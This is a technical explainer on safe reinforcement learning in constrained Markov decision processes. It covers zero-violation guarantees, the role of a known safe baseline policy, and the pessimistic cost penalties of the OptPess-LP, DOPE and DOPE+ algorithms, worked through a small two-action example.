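# Zero-violation and conservative exploration from a known safe baseline policy

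## The problem of learning without one unsafe episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes the outcome, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At first it knows little about the environment, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot predict. Most methods go through a great many bad trials before they perform well. Those trials do no harm in a simulator, but they can cause harm when the agent is driving a car on a public road or controlling a power grid in service.

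Zero-violation exploration requires an agent to respect a safety limit from its first trial to its last. Most methods with proven guarantees start from a baseline policy that is already known to satisfy the limit, though it may perform poorly. The agent relies on this baseline while it gathers data and departs from it as the data allow. In the related problem of conservative exploration, the agent also starts from an existing policy, but it must avoid collecting much less reward than that policy would have collected.

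### States, policies and costs

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ it sees the state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$. It then receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ and incurs a cost $c_h(s_h,a_h)$, both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)$. For a self-driving car, the reward might measure progress towards the destination, and the cost might be 1 whenever the car crosses the middle of the road. The starting state of each episode is drawn afresh from the same distribution, so the model cannot describe damage that carries over from one episode to the next.

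A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The agent fixes a policy $\pi_k$ before episode $k$, using what it saw in earlier episodes, and follows it to the end. It knows the states, the actions and the episode length, but not $P$, $r$ or $c$. It sees noisy samples of reward and cost only for the state-action pairs it visits. The problem is tabular when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent learns about each state-action pair separately.

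Two numbers summarise a policy, its expected total reward (also called its expected return) and its expected total cost over an episode:

$$V_r^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_c^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The expectation runs over the agent's own random choices and over the environment's. The constraint is a cost limit $\tau$, and the best safe policy $\pi^*$ is the one that solves

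$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le\tau .$$

Papers use different conventions for this problem. Some minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower limit on a "utility" instead of an upper limit on a cost. These versions are mathematically the same after a change of sign.

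A change of variables makes the problem easier to handle. Let $q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure, and

$$V_c^{\pi}=\sum_{h,s,a} q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,c_h(s,a),$$

with the same formula for reward. Both totals are therefore linear in $q$, and anyone who knew the environment could find $\pi^*$ by linear programming. Linearity also governs what happens when the agent tosses a weighted coin before the episode and runs one policy on heads and another on tails. The expected cost of the draw is the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. This operation, mixing, is behind much of what follows.

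### An example with two actions

The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Each episode has one step, and the cost limit is 0.5. Action A is familiar, costs 0.3 and earns 0.4. Action B is new, costs 0.6 and earns 1.0, but the agent does not know its cost. All of these figures are averages, and a single run may come out higher or lower.

Suppose the expected rewards and costs of A and B were known. Playing B with probability $p$ and A otherwise has expected cost $0.3(1-p)+0.6p=0.3+0.3p$, which stays within the limit of 0.5 as long as $p\le 2/3$. The expected reward is $0.4+0.6p$, which rises with $p$, so the best safe policy plays B two thirds of the time and earns 0.8. Playing A every time would earn half as much, and playing B every time would break the limit. A decision problem without a constraint always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but adding a constraint can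 make randomising necessary, as it does here.

The usual yardstick for a learning agent is its regret, the reward it loses over all episodes compared with running the best safe policy from the start:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

An agent that plays A forever loses 0.4 per episode relative to the best safe policy, or 400 over a thousand episodes. Its regret is linear in $K$ because it never improves. Theorists ask for sublinear regret, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But low regret alone doesn't show that an agent is safe. An agent that plays B every time has a regret of −0.2 per episode because its unsafe policy earns more than the best safe one.

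### What the zero-violation guarantee covers

The safety requirement is a separate condition. In the form that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave it, the agent must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}\le\tau\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that the user picks. There are two kinds of chance in this formula, one inside $V_c$ and one outside it, and it is easy to run them together.

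$V_c$ averages over the randomness of a single episode, so the limit applies to a policy's average cost, and a particular run may cost more. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their guarantee also covers only the average. Because expected cost can't be observed directly, they estimate it in experiments by averaging over separate test runs. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality a policy within the limit can cost $4\tau$ or more in at most a quarter of its runs. The limit alone doesn't imply a much stronger bound. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost limit of 25 that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit.

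Their measurements suggest that such policies occur in practice. They trained five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. Most of the policies had a mean cost above the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization kept its mean cost to 19 on the easiest task, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. These figures show how far the tail can be from the mean, but they do not test the methods that this report describes, because none of the five algorithms comes with a zero-violation proof.

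This matters most when the cost represents a catastrophe. Let an episode cost 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Then $V_c^{\pi}$ is the probability of a crash, and with $\tau=0.01$ an agent can satisfy the constraint in every one of 10,000 episodes while crashing about 100 times. "Zero violation" means that no policy exceeds the limit, so accidents can still happen. A stricter formulation requires the realised cost of each episode to stay within the limit with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list it among seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute the popularity of the expected-cost version to its having the same structure as expected reward, which lets theorists reuse existing tools.

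The probability outside $V_c$ applies to the whole learning process. The agent judges untried policies by pessimistic cost estimates, which are raised to account for its uncertainty. Unlucky samples can still make some of these estimates too low, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ this never happens, and all $K$ policies stay within the limit. A separate guarantee of $1-\delta$ for each episode would be far weaker. With $\delta=0.05$, it would allow about 50 unsafe policies in 1,000 episodes. Under the joint guarantee, at least 95% of learning processes contain no unsafe policy. The theorem does not limit the number of violations in the rest.

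### Guarantees on total violation

Many algorithms bound only the signed total $\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau)$, in which an episode below the limit offsets an episode above it. An agent can therefore exceed the limit repeatedly and still finish with a total of zero, whereas the zero-violation guarantee requires every episode to stay within the limit.

An intermediate notion adds up only the excesses, without letting episodes under the limit offset them. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets out all three notions, and the two-action example shows how they differ. Suppose the agent plays A, then B, then B again, and repeats this for 3,000 episodes. Each A is 0.2 under the limit and each B is 0.1 over it.

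| Notion | Quantity, with $[x]_+=\max\{0,x\}$ | Result for A, B, B repeated over 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed total | $\big[\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau)\big]_+$ | 0 |
| Positive-part total | $\sum_k \big[V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big]_+$ | 200 |
| Zero violation | $V_c^{\pi_k}\le\tau$ for every $k$ | fails in 2,000 episodes |

The signed total lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, but avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Yu and colleagues cite reports of algorithms that oscillate around the limit in practice, so the effect is not limited to contrived examples. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) show that in one-step problems, if the cost alternates between $\epsilon$ above the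 limit and $\epsilon$ below it, the signed total never exceeds $\epsilon$, while the positive-part total grows to $\epsilon K/2$. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that a slowly growing positive-part total forces the signed total to grow slowly too, but a signed total of zero is compatible with a positive-part total that grows in proportion to $K$.

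If the positive-part total is at most $V$, then at most $V/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more, since each of them contributes at least $\epsilon$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use this to show that the share of such episodes tends to zero under their algorithm. They say that the algorithm, by design, cannot ensure safety in every episode. Even the weakest notion may be appropriate for a signed budget, such as a firm's spending over a year, but not where a single bad episode does lasting harm.

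Stradi and colleagues observe that researchers use the word "hard" in two senses. Yu and colleagues use "hard violation" for the positive-part total. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), which studies the one-step version of the problem, reserves "hard constraints" for those that must be satisfied in every round.

The zero-violation criterion also treats randomness in a slightly odd way. The rotation A, B, B and the best safe plan both play B in two thirds of episodes and earn the same average reward, yet the rotation violates the limit 2,000 times and the best safe plan never does. This is because the criterion applies to the policy the agent fixed beforehand, including any coin flip. The best safe plan commits the agent to a weighted coin with an expected cost of 0.5, while the rotation commits it to B, with an expected cost of 0.6, in two of every three episodes.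 But when the coin selects B, whoever bears the cost faces the same expected cost of 0.6 as under the rotation.

### Why the first episode needs prior knowledge

An agent with no information about the environment cannot satisfy the zero-violation condition, and a one-step problem is enough to prove this.

An agent that doesn't know which actions are safe cannot, in general, guarantee a safe first episode. An example with two actions and a limit $\tau < 1/2$ on expected cost shows why. In one possible world the first action costs 1 and the second costs 0, and in the other these costs are swapped. The agent has no data before the first episode, so its first policy must be the same in both worlds. If that policy plays the first action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is $1/2$ or more, and the policy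 exceeds $\tau$ in that world.

Choosing $p$ at random does not help. Every possible value is unsafe in at least one of the two worlds, so the probabilities of an unsafe start in each world add up to at least 1. In one of them, the agent therefore starts unsafely with probability at least $1/2$, which rules out any guarantee with $\delta$ below $1/2$.

Each world has an action with zero cost, so a safe policy exists in both, but the agent does not know which policy is safe. The argument also needs $\tau < 1/2$. At $\tau = 1/2$, choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss has an expected cost of exactly $1/2$ in either world, so the agent has a safe first policy. In that case, the bounds on the costs are already enough to identify a safe policy, though one with no slack.

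The difficulty can last beyond the first episode. In the one-step and tree-structured setting, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that, in general, any algorithm that keeps the cost under the threshold in every round with high probability has linear regret. Sublinear regret becomes possible if the agent knows a strategy that keeps the cost strictly below the threshold. Liu and colleagues showed the same for CMDPs, and Yu and colleagues credit them with the first algorithm that combines zero violation with sublinear regret.

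*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) explains why the known policy must satisfy the limit strictly. Suppose the agent can certify some set of actions as safe, but for every action outside the set, there is an environment that makes the action unsafe and is consistent with everything the agent could learn inside the set. Then an agent that must be safe in every round can never leave the set. If the best safe action lies outside, the agent loses at least a fixed amount in every round. A safe starting point is therefore not enough, because the agent must also be able to learn about actions outside the set by taking actions inside it.

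In the two-action example, suppose A costs exactly 0.5, the limit, instead of 0.3. The agent still knows that always playing A is safe, but if B costs more than 0.5, playing it with any positive probability pushes the expected cost over the limit. The agent cannot rule this out without trying B, so it plays A forever, even if B costs only 0.2 and would be the better and safer choice. When A costs 0.3, the agent can safely play B with a small enough probability whatever B costs, because costs never exceed 1.

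Vignola and colleagues, who study robots and other systems with continuous states, assume the agent has a rough model of the environment with a known error bound instead of a ready-made policy. They require that at least one policy stay below the limit by a fixed margin in every environment within that error bound. The agent can then compute a safe policy before it acts. The two-world argument still applies, and they accept it, writing that safe exploration is an ill-posed problem without structural assumptions.

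### The baseline, its slack and the Slater margin

Most of the theory takes the direct route and assumes a baseline policy. The most recent statement comes from Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, who let rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next while the environment's dynamics and average costs stay fixed. Their agent knows a policy $\pi_0$ and a number $\beta$ such that

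$$V_c^{\pi_0}\le\beta<\tau .$$

The slack of the baseline is the gap $d=\tau-\beta$. A baseline with positive slack is strictly safe. With several constraints, the slack is the smallest gap.

Earlier papers, including those by Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, assumed that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost exactly. An upper bound is easier to provide, since an engineer can often vouch for a limit without knowing the average. If the baseline is strictly safe, the agent doesn't need even the bound, because Kitamura and colleagues remark that it can estimate an unknown slack by running the baseline for a while, with little overhead. Stradi and colleagues argue that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" option that violates no constraint and so can serve as the baseline.

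The slack describes what the agent knows at the start. A different quantity, the Slater margin, describes what the environment permits. It is the largest slack that any policy attains:

$$\rho=\tau-\min_{\pi}V_c^{\pi}.$$

The name comes from Slater's condition in constrained optimisation, which requires some point to satisfy the constraints strictly. The agent knows $d$ but usually not $\rho$, and $d\le\rho$ always. The two can differ because the baseline may not be the most cautious policy available, or because the bound $\beta$ may overstate the baseline's true cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the margin as measuring the size of the feasible region. "Depth" might be a better word than "size", since $\rho$ measures how far the most cautious policy's cost is below the limit, not how many policies are safe.

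In the running example, the baseline plays A every time. It costs 0.3, so its slack is $d=0.2$. No policy costs less, so the Slater margin is also $\rho=0.2$. If the engineers could guarantee only that A costs at most 0.4, the slack would fall to 0.1 and the Slater margin would stay at 0.2. If the agent also had an idle action with no cost and no reward, the Slater margin would rise to 0.5 and the baseline's slack would stay at 0.2.

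Before the first episode, the agent knows that A has a cost of 0.3 and that the limit is 0.5. It knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 1. The plan that earns 0.8 depends on B's cost being 0.6, and the agent can learn that value only by playing B.

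## How an untried policy is certified safe

When episodes have several steps, the agent can learn about a policy without running it, because policies share choices. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are more than $10^{69}$ deterministic policies, but all of them are built from the same 500 choices (one action, in one state, at one step). Data from one policy therefore help the agent evaluate every policy that makes some of the same choices. The agent estimates the consequences of each choice, allows for the error in each estimate, and adds up the results along the paths that an untried policy would take. This gives an upper bound on the policy's expected cost. If the bound is within the limit, the agent may run the policy.

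Three algorithms use this method. Liu and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP in 2021, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) followed in 2022, and Yu and colleagues refined DOPE into DOPE+. Their safety proofs are much the same. The algorithms differ mainly in how large an allowance they make for error, and too large an allowance rules out high-reward policies that are safe.

### Counts, estimates and widths

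Let $N_h^k(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$. For each such choice the agent keeps two kinds of estimate. The empirical cost $\hat c_h(s,a)$ is the average of the costs it observed there, and the empirical transition probability $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is the fraction of visits after which the environment moved to $s'$. Liu and colleagues give every estimate the same confidence width:

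$$\beta_h^k(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max\{1,N_h^k(s,a)\}}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16S^2AHK}{\delta}.$$

The width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the agent needs four times as many visits to halve it. In the problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, run for 10,000 episodes with $\delta=0.05$, $Z$ is about 23.5, and the width is 0.48 after 100 visits and 0.048 after 10,000. Below 24 visits the width exceeds 1, which gives no information about a cost between 0 and 1. Increasing the certainty by cutting $\delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, makes the widths only 9% larger.

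### One event that covers everything

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its mean, the probability that any single estimate is off by more than its width is at most $2e^{-Z}$, or $\delta/(8S^2AHK)$. The union bound says that the probability of at least one such error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. There is one transition estimate for each combination of state, action, next state, step and possible number of visits up to $K$, so the sum over all $S^2AHK$ of them is at most $\delta/8$. The cost estimates are fewer and add less.

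The factor $K$ accounts for the possible numbers of visits, which depend on the samples because the agent chooses its actions based on what it has seen. For instance, an agent that drops an action after a run of bad luck never corrects its too-low average. An inequality for a fixed sample size therefore does not apply. Liu and colleagues instead imagine that $K$ samples are drawn in advance for every state, action and step, and that the agent's $n$-th visit reveals the $n$-th of them. The agent's average is then always the average of the first $n$ samples for some $n$ up to $K$, and the union bound covers every such $n$.

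The good event is the outcome in which every estimate stays within its width. This fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, and the other half of $\delta$ goes to a separate condition on visit counts that only the regret analysis needs. When the good event holds, the true environment belongs to every episode's confidence set, the set of all models within the stated widths of the estimates. The rest of the argument is then deterministic. Because the good event concerns only a finite list of costs and probabilities, it applies to all of the infinitely many policies the agent might consider, including those it has never run.

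### Why uncertainty about costs is not enough

In a one-step problem the agent can add the width to the estimated cost. Suppose it has played B 400 times in a run of 1,000 episodes and has observed an average cost of 0.6. With $\delta=0.05$ the width is 0.18, so the pessimistic cost estimate is 0.78. Taking A's cost of 0.3 as known, the agent can certify any policy that plays B with probability up to 0.41. Before it had any data on B, it had to assume a cost of 1 and could certify a probability of at most 0.29. If it knew B's cost exactly, the limit would be two thirds.

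This recipe fails when there is more than one step. Suppose the example has a second step, and A and B no longer cost anything themselves. Instead, A leads to a hazardous state with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. The hazardous state costs 1 and the only other state at that step costs 0, so the expected costs of A and B are still 0.3 and 0.6. The limit is still 0.5. Suppose also that the agent knows all of these costs exactly, so the recipe has no uncertainty about cost to add.

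The agent tries B 25 times and lands in the hazardous state 12 times. It therefore estimates the cost of always playing B at 0.48, which is within the limit, and declares the policy safe, although the true cost is 0.6. An underestimate at least this large happens in about 15% of runs of 25 tries. A policy's expected cost depends on the transition probabilities as well as the cost of each action, and here the error is entirely in the estimated transition probabilities. Yu and colleagues point out more generally that a correct upper bound on the cost of each action doesn't yield an upper bound on the cost of a policy when the agent evaluates that policy in a slightly wrong model.

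### The value difference lemma

To size the missing allowance, one needs to know exactly how errors in a model change the expected cost of a policy. Write $V^{\pi}(c,P)$ for the expected total cost of $\pi$ under costs $c$ and transition probabilities $P$. With the true $c$ and $P$ this is the quantity $V_c^{\pi}$ that the limit applies to. Write $V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s')$ for the cost-to-go, the expected cost in the true environment from step $h+1$ to the end for an agent that is in state $s'$ and follows $\pi$. For any alternative costs $\tilde c$ and any alternative model $\hat P$, the value difference lemma states that

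$$V^{\pi}(\tilde c,\hat P)-V^{\pi}(c,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big((\tilde c_h-c_h)(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}(\hat P_h-P_h)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s')\Big)\Big].$$

We can see why by starting with an episode in the true environment and replacing its steps with the model's one at a time, from the first to the last, until all $H$ steps come from the model. Each replacement changes the expected total cost in two ways. The cost at that step changes from $c_h$ to $\tilde c_h$, and the transition probabilities change from $P_h$ to $\hat P_h$, which changes how often the agent reaches high-cost states. These two changes are the two terms inside the sum, and adding them over all steps gives the whole difference.

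In the two-step example, the lemma has one nonzero term. The model's probability for the hazardous state is 0.12 too low and the cost-to-go there is 1, so the cost estimate is also 0.12 too low.

The lemma is useful because its expectation is over paths in $\hat P$, a model the agent has, so the agent can compute how often the policy would visit each state in that model. The unknown quantities appear only inside the brackets, and on the good event the widths bound all of them.

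### The first penalty, and the proof of zero violation

OptPess-LP evaluates policies in the empirical model. On the good event each transition probability is off by at most $\beta$, there are $S$ possible next states, and the cost-to-go is never more than $H$. The transition term in the lemma is therefore no lower than $-HS\beta$. The observed cost may also be too low, by up to another $\beta$. Liu and colleagues add enough to cancel both:

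$$\tilde c_h(s,a)=\hat c_h(s,a)+(1+HS)\,\beta_h^k(s,a).$$

With this pessimistic cost estimate, every term in the lemma's sum is zero or positive, whatever the policy. It follows that, for every policy that meets the limit in the agent's own calculation,

$$V^{\pi}(c,P)\;\le\;V^{\pi}(\tilde c,\hat P)\;\le\;\tau .$$

The good event gives the first inequality and the agent's test gives the second. While the estimates are still too imprecise for the test to be useful, the agent runs the baseline, which is safe by assumption. One good event covers all $K$ episodes, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs in those episodes is within the limit.

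The safety argument holds however the agent chooses among the policies that pass the test. The agent can choose by a heavily inflated reward estimate, as these algorithms do to explore. It can also use a mediocre policy from a program that stopped early, provided that policy passes.

The proof is short because the allowance is larger than necessary. The two-step example has three states, counting the starting one, so $1+HS=7$. Over a million episodes with $\delta=0.05$, the allowance on B after 25 tries is about 6.7, although no episode can cost more than 1. Always playing B correctly fails the test, but the agent needs about 113,500 tries of B to bring the allowance down to 0.1. The only error that could matter here is in the probability of reaching the hazardous state, and an allowance of a single width would reach 0.1 after about 2,300 tries. The formula allows for three next states and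 a cost-to-go of 2, but only one next state has any cost, and its cost is 1.

### DOPE: a width for each transition

The next two algorithms add the cost width and then a separate penalty $U$ for the transitions, and they shrink $U$. DOPE, as Yu and colleagues describe it, starts from the observation that rare transitions are easier to pin down in absolute terms than common ones, because the frequency of a rare outcome varies less from sample to sample. With $L=\ln(HSAK/\delta)$, it gives each next state its own width,

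$$\epsilon(s'\mid s,a,h)=2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,L}{\max\{1,N-1\}}}+\frac{14L}{3\max\{1,N-1\}},$$

and sets the penalty at

$$U(s,a,h)=2H\sum_{s'}\epsilon(s'\mid s,a,h).$$

In the problem with 10 states, a transition that occurs once in a hundred visits has a width of 0.017 after 10,000 visits, compared with 0.048 under the uniform formula. The reduction grows with the number of states. Since the probabilities sum to 1, their square roots sum to at most $\sqrt S$, so with enough data the penalty grows as $\sqrt S$ rather than $S$.

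The factor of 2 compensates for DOPE's freedom in choosing a transition model. DOPE chooses a policy and a model together, can use any model in the confidence set, and tests the policy's cost in the chosen model. It can therefore pick a model in which a high-reward policy appears to have an unusually low cost.

This is safe because the penalty covers the distance between any two models in the set. The true model and the chosen model $P'$ each lie within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. By the value difference lemma, switching from one to the other changes a policy's expected cost by no more than the total of $U$ along its path. Writing $R$ for the cost width,

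$$V^{\pi}(c,P)\le V^{\pi}(c,P')+V^{\pi}(U,P')\le V^{\pi}(\hat c+R+U,\,P')\le\tau .$$

The chain holds for every $P'$ in the set, including the one that makes the policy look safest. In the two-step example, let $w$ be the width for the hazardous state after B. The agent may assume a probability as low as $0.48-w$, but the penalty on B is at least $4w$, so the estimated cost is at least $0.48+3w$. The true probability is at most $0.48+w$.

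Being able to choose a model helps the agent find policies that pass. On the good event, the true model is always among the candidates, so the agent can choose a policy that passes in the true model even if it fails in the empirical one.

### A penalty that could rise

Yu and colleagues found that DOPE's penalty can increase as visits accumulate, even though more data should make the agent more certain. The confidence width of a transition depends on both its estimated probability and its visit count, and a new observation can change the estimate enough to increase the width despite the higher count.

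Suppose there are two states, and the agent has taken an action 1,000 times and always ended up in the same one. If it moves to the other state on the next visit, the sum of the two widths rises from 0.443 to 0.451 with $L=18.4$, because the observed outcomes are more varied and their probabilities are therefore harder to estimate.

The chain of inequalities above still holds, so no unsafe policy passes the test, but this problem undermines the proof that some policy always passes. After an initial period of running the baseline, the algorithm has to solve a planning problem in every episode. The analysis shows that this problem always has a solution by showing that the baseline passes the test and continues to pass it. The baseline is only guaranteed to continue passing if the penalty never increases. If the penalty rises, there could be an episode in which no policy passes. OptPess-LP avoids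 this because it tests the baseline again in each episode and returns to it when the estimates are too crude.

Yu and colleagues repair the penalty by replacing the sum of the widths with the largest value that it could have for a given count:

$$\varepsilon(s,a,h)=2\sqrt{\frac{SL}{\max\{1,N-1\}}}+\frac{14SL}{3\max\{1,N-1\}}.$$

This depends only on the count and can only fall. They call the flaw minor, and the repair does leave the order of the penalty unchanged, but it has a drawback where transitions are nearly deterministic. In the two-state example, the repaired quantity is 0.556 before the surprising visit, about a quarter more than the sum it replaces, and an agent with many states would lose more.

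### The law of total variance

DOPE still sets its penalty as if each mistaken transition could change the remaining cost by $H$. DOPE+ replaces this factor of $H$ with a multiple of $\sqrt H$, using two facts about how costs vary.

Errors in the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ matter only if the cost-to-go differs between the possible next states. If it is the same wherever the agent lands, the errors cancel, because the true and estimated probabilities both sum to 1. The effect of the errors therefore depends on the spread of the cost-to-go over the possible next states, which can be measured by its variance.

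This spread also can't be large at every step. Suppose a forecast of an episode's total cost is revised after each step to reflect what has happened. The revisions are uncorrelated, because any change that could be predicted should already have been in the forecast. By the law of total variance, their variances therefore add up to the variance of the total cost, which is at most of order $H^2$ because the total cost lies between 0 and $H$. If a skid in the first minute largely decides the cost of a whole drive, the variance is large at that step but small at the later ones.

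An analysis that examines each step in isolation has to allow a variance of $H^2$ every time, or $H^3$ over the episode. Yu and colleagues prove that the sum is at most $2H^2$, for any policy and any model in the confidence set. The error in a policy's estimated cost depends on the square root of this sum, and so it falls by a factor of order $\sqrt H$. Their penalty is

$$U(s,a,h)=8\sqrt H\,\varepsilon(s,a,h)+4S\sqrt{\frac{HA}{K}}+\frac{2\sqrt{HK/A}\,L+\eta}{\max\{1,N-1\}},$$

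where $\eta$ is a large constant that grows as $H^2S^2L^2$. The extra terms come largely from bookkeeping. The variance bound is a statement about a whole episode, whereas a penalty must consist of separate charges for each visit. In the journal version, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the error bound as a function of the estimated transition model, whose choice the algorithm can optimise. The model that the agent picks then affects the allowance as well as the estimated cost.

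The table compares the terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. The last column gives their size for 100 states and 100 steps as a multiple of $\sqrt{L/N}$, ignoring the small difference between $L$ and $Z$.

| Algorithm | Penalty for transition errors | Model used in the test | Size for $H=S=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $HS\beta$ | the empirical model | 10,000 |
| DOPE | $2H\sum_{s'}\epsilon(s'\mid s,a,h)$, repaired to $2H\varepsilon(s,a,h)$ | any model in the confidence set | 4,000 |
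| DOPE+ | $8\sqrt H\,\varepsilon(s,a,h)$ plus the extra terms | any model in the confidence set | 1,600 |

In small problems the order can reverse. By these formulas, the repaired DOPE penalty is smaller than OptPess-LP's only with more than 16 states, and the leading term of DOPE+ is smaller than DOPE's only when episodes have more than 16 steps.

The extra terms are a more serious obstacle in practice. One of them, $4S\sqrt{HA/K}$, does not shrink as data come in. Over an episode, it adds $4H^{1.5}S\sqrt{A/K}$ to the estimated cost of every policy. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this comes to 28 when $K$ is 10,000, although no episode can cost more than 10. It falls to 1 only when $K$ is 8 million.

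Yu and colleagues also compared DOPE+ with DOPE in a simulation with three states and 30 steps, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. Neither algorithm exceeded the limit in any episode, and DOPE+ lost less reward. But with the constants in the 2024 theorem, $\eta$ alone would have added more than 100,000 to the cost of each step throughout the experiment, so no policy would have passed the test. The runs almost certainly used much smaller constants. If so, the theorem does not explain why they never exceeded the limit.

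## Choosing a policy that explores within the certified set

In most episodes many policies pass the safety test, and the agent has to pick one policy from this certified set to run. If it picks the one with the highest estimated reward, it may never find the best safe policy, because a pessimistic cost estimate adds the largest penalty to the actions that the agent has tried least.

The best safe policy usually fails the test as well. In the running example, after 400 plays of B, the agent estimates this policy's cost at 0.62 instead of 0.5 and rejects it. Whenever the constraint makes a difference, the best safe policy's cost equals the limit, so any allowance for error puts the estimate over the limit. More data shrinks this allowance but doesn't eliminate it, so the agent can get closer and closer to the best safe policy but can't run it.

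### Why ordinary optimism is not enough

A standard way to make a reinforcement learning agent explore is to raise its reward estimate for each action by an amount that shrinks as the agent tries that action more. This makes little-tried actions look attractive. If one turns out to be good, the agent gains, and if not, the estimate soon falls. Without a constraint, it is enough to assign untried actions the largest possible reward.

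With a constraint, this can fail completely. Add a third action, C, to the running example, with a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.7. Suppose the agent knows A and C well and has never tried B. As before, it can play B with a probability of at most 0.29, and only if it plays A the rest of the time, since C leaves no slack. Even if the agent assumes B has the maximum reward of 1, it estimates that this mixture earns 0.57. Playing C every time earns 0.7, so the agent always plays C. It never learns that B costs only 0.6 and that mixing A and B could earn 0.8, which is 0.1 more per episode than C earns.

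The agent would try B only if its estimate of B's reward exceeded 1.45, which is more than any action can earn. The estimate therefore has to compensate for both the uncertainty about B's reward and the small probability with which the agent is allowed to play B.

### A bonus scaled by H/d

The remedy is to enlarge the reward bonus by a factor of order $H/d$, the episode length divided by the baseline's slack. The argument for this factor uses a mixture that runs the best safe policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. The agent never has to compute this mixture.

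Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which the agent overestimates the mixture's expected cost. The true cost of the mixture is at most $\gamma\tau+(1-\gamma)(\tau-d)=\tau-(1-\gamma)d$, so the mixture passes the test whenever $\Delta\le(1-\gamma)d$. Start with $\gamma=1$ and lower it until the mixture passes. If $\pi^*$ itself passes, there is nothing to make up. Otherwise, at the largest $\gamma$ that passes, the estimated cost is exactly $\tau$, and therefore

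$$\Delta\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,d .$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the baseline in a share $1-\gamma$ of episodes loses at most $(1-\gamma)H$ in expected reward, because no episode earns more than $H$. Now suppose that the agent adds $H/d$ units of reward for every unit by which it may have overestimated cost. The mixture's estimated reward then rises by at least

$$\frac{H}{d}\,\Delta\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)H ,$$

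which covers everything that mixing can lose. In the agent's calculation the mixture looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ really is. The agent runs the certified policy with the highest estimated reward, and the mixture is a certified policy, so the estimate for the policy it runs is also at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$. The argument needs the baseline to pass the test, since otherwise no value of $\gamma$ may work. That is why the agent begins by running the baseline until its estimates are good enough.

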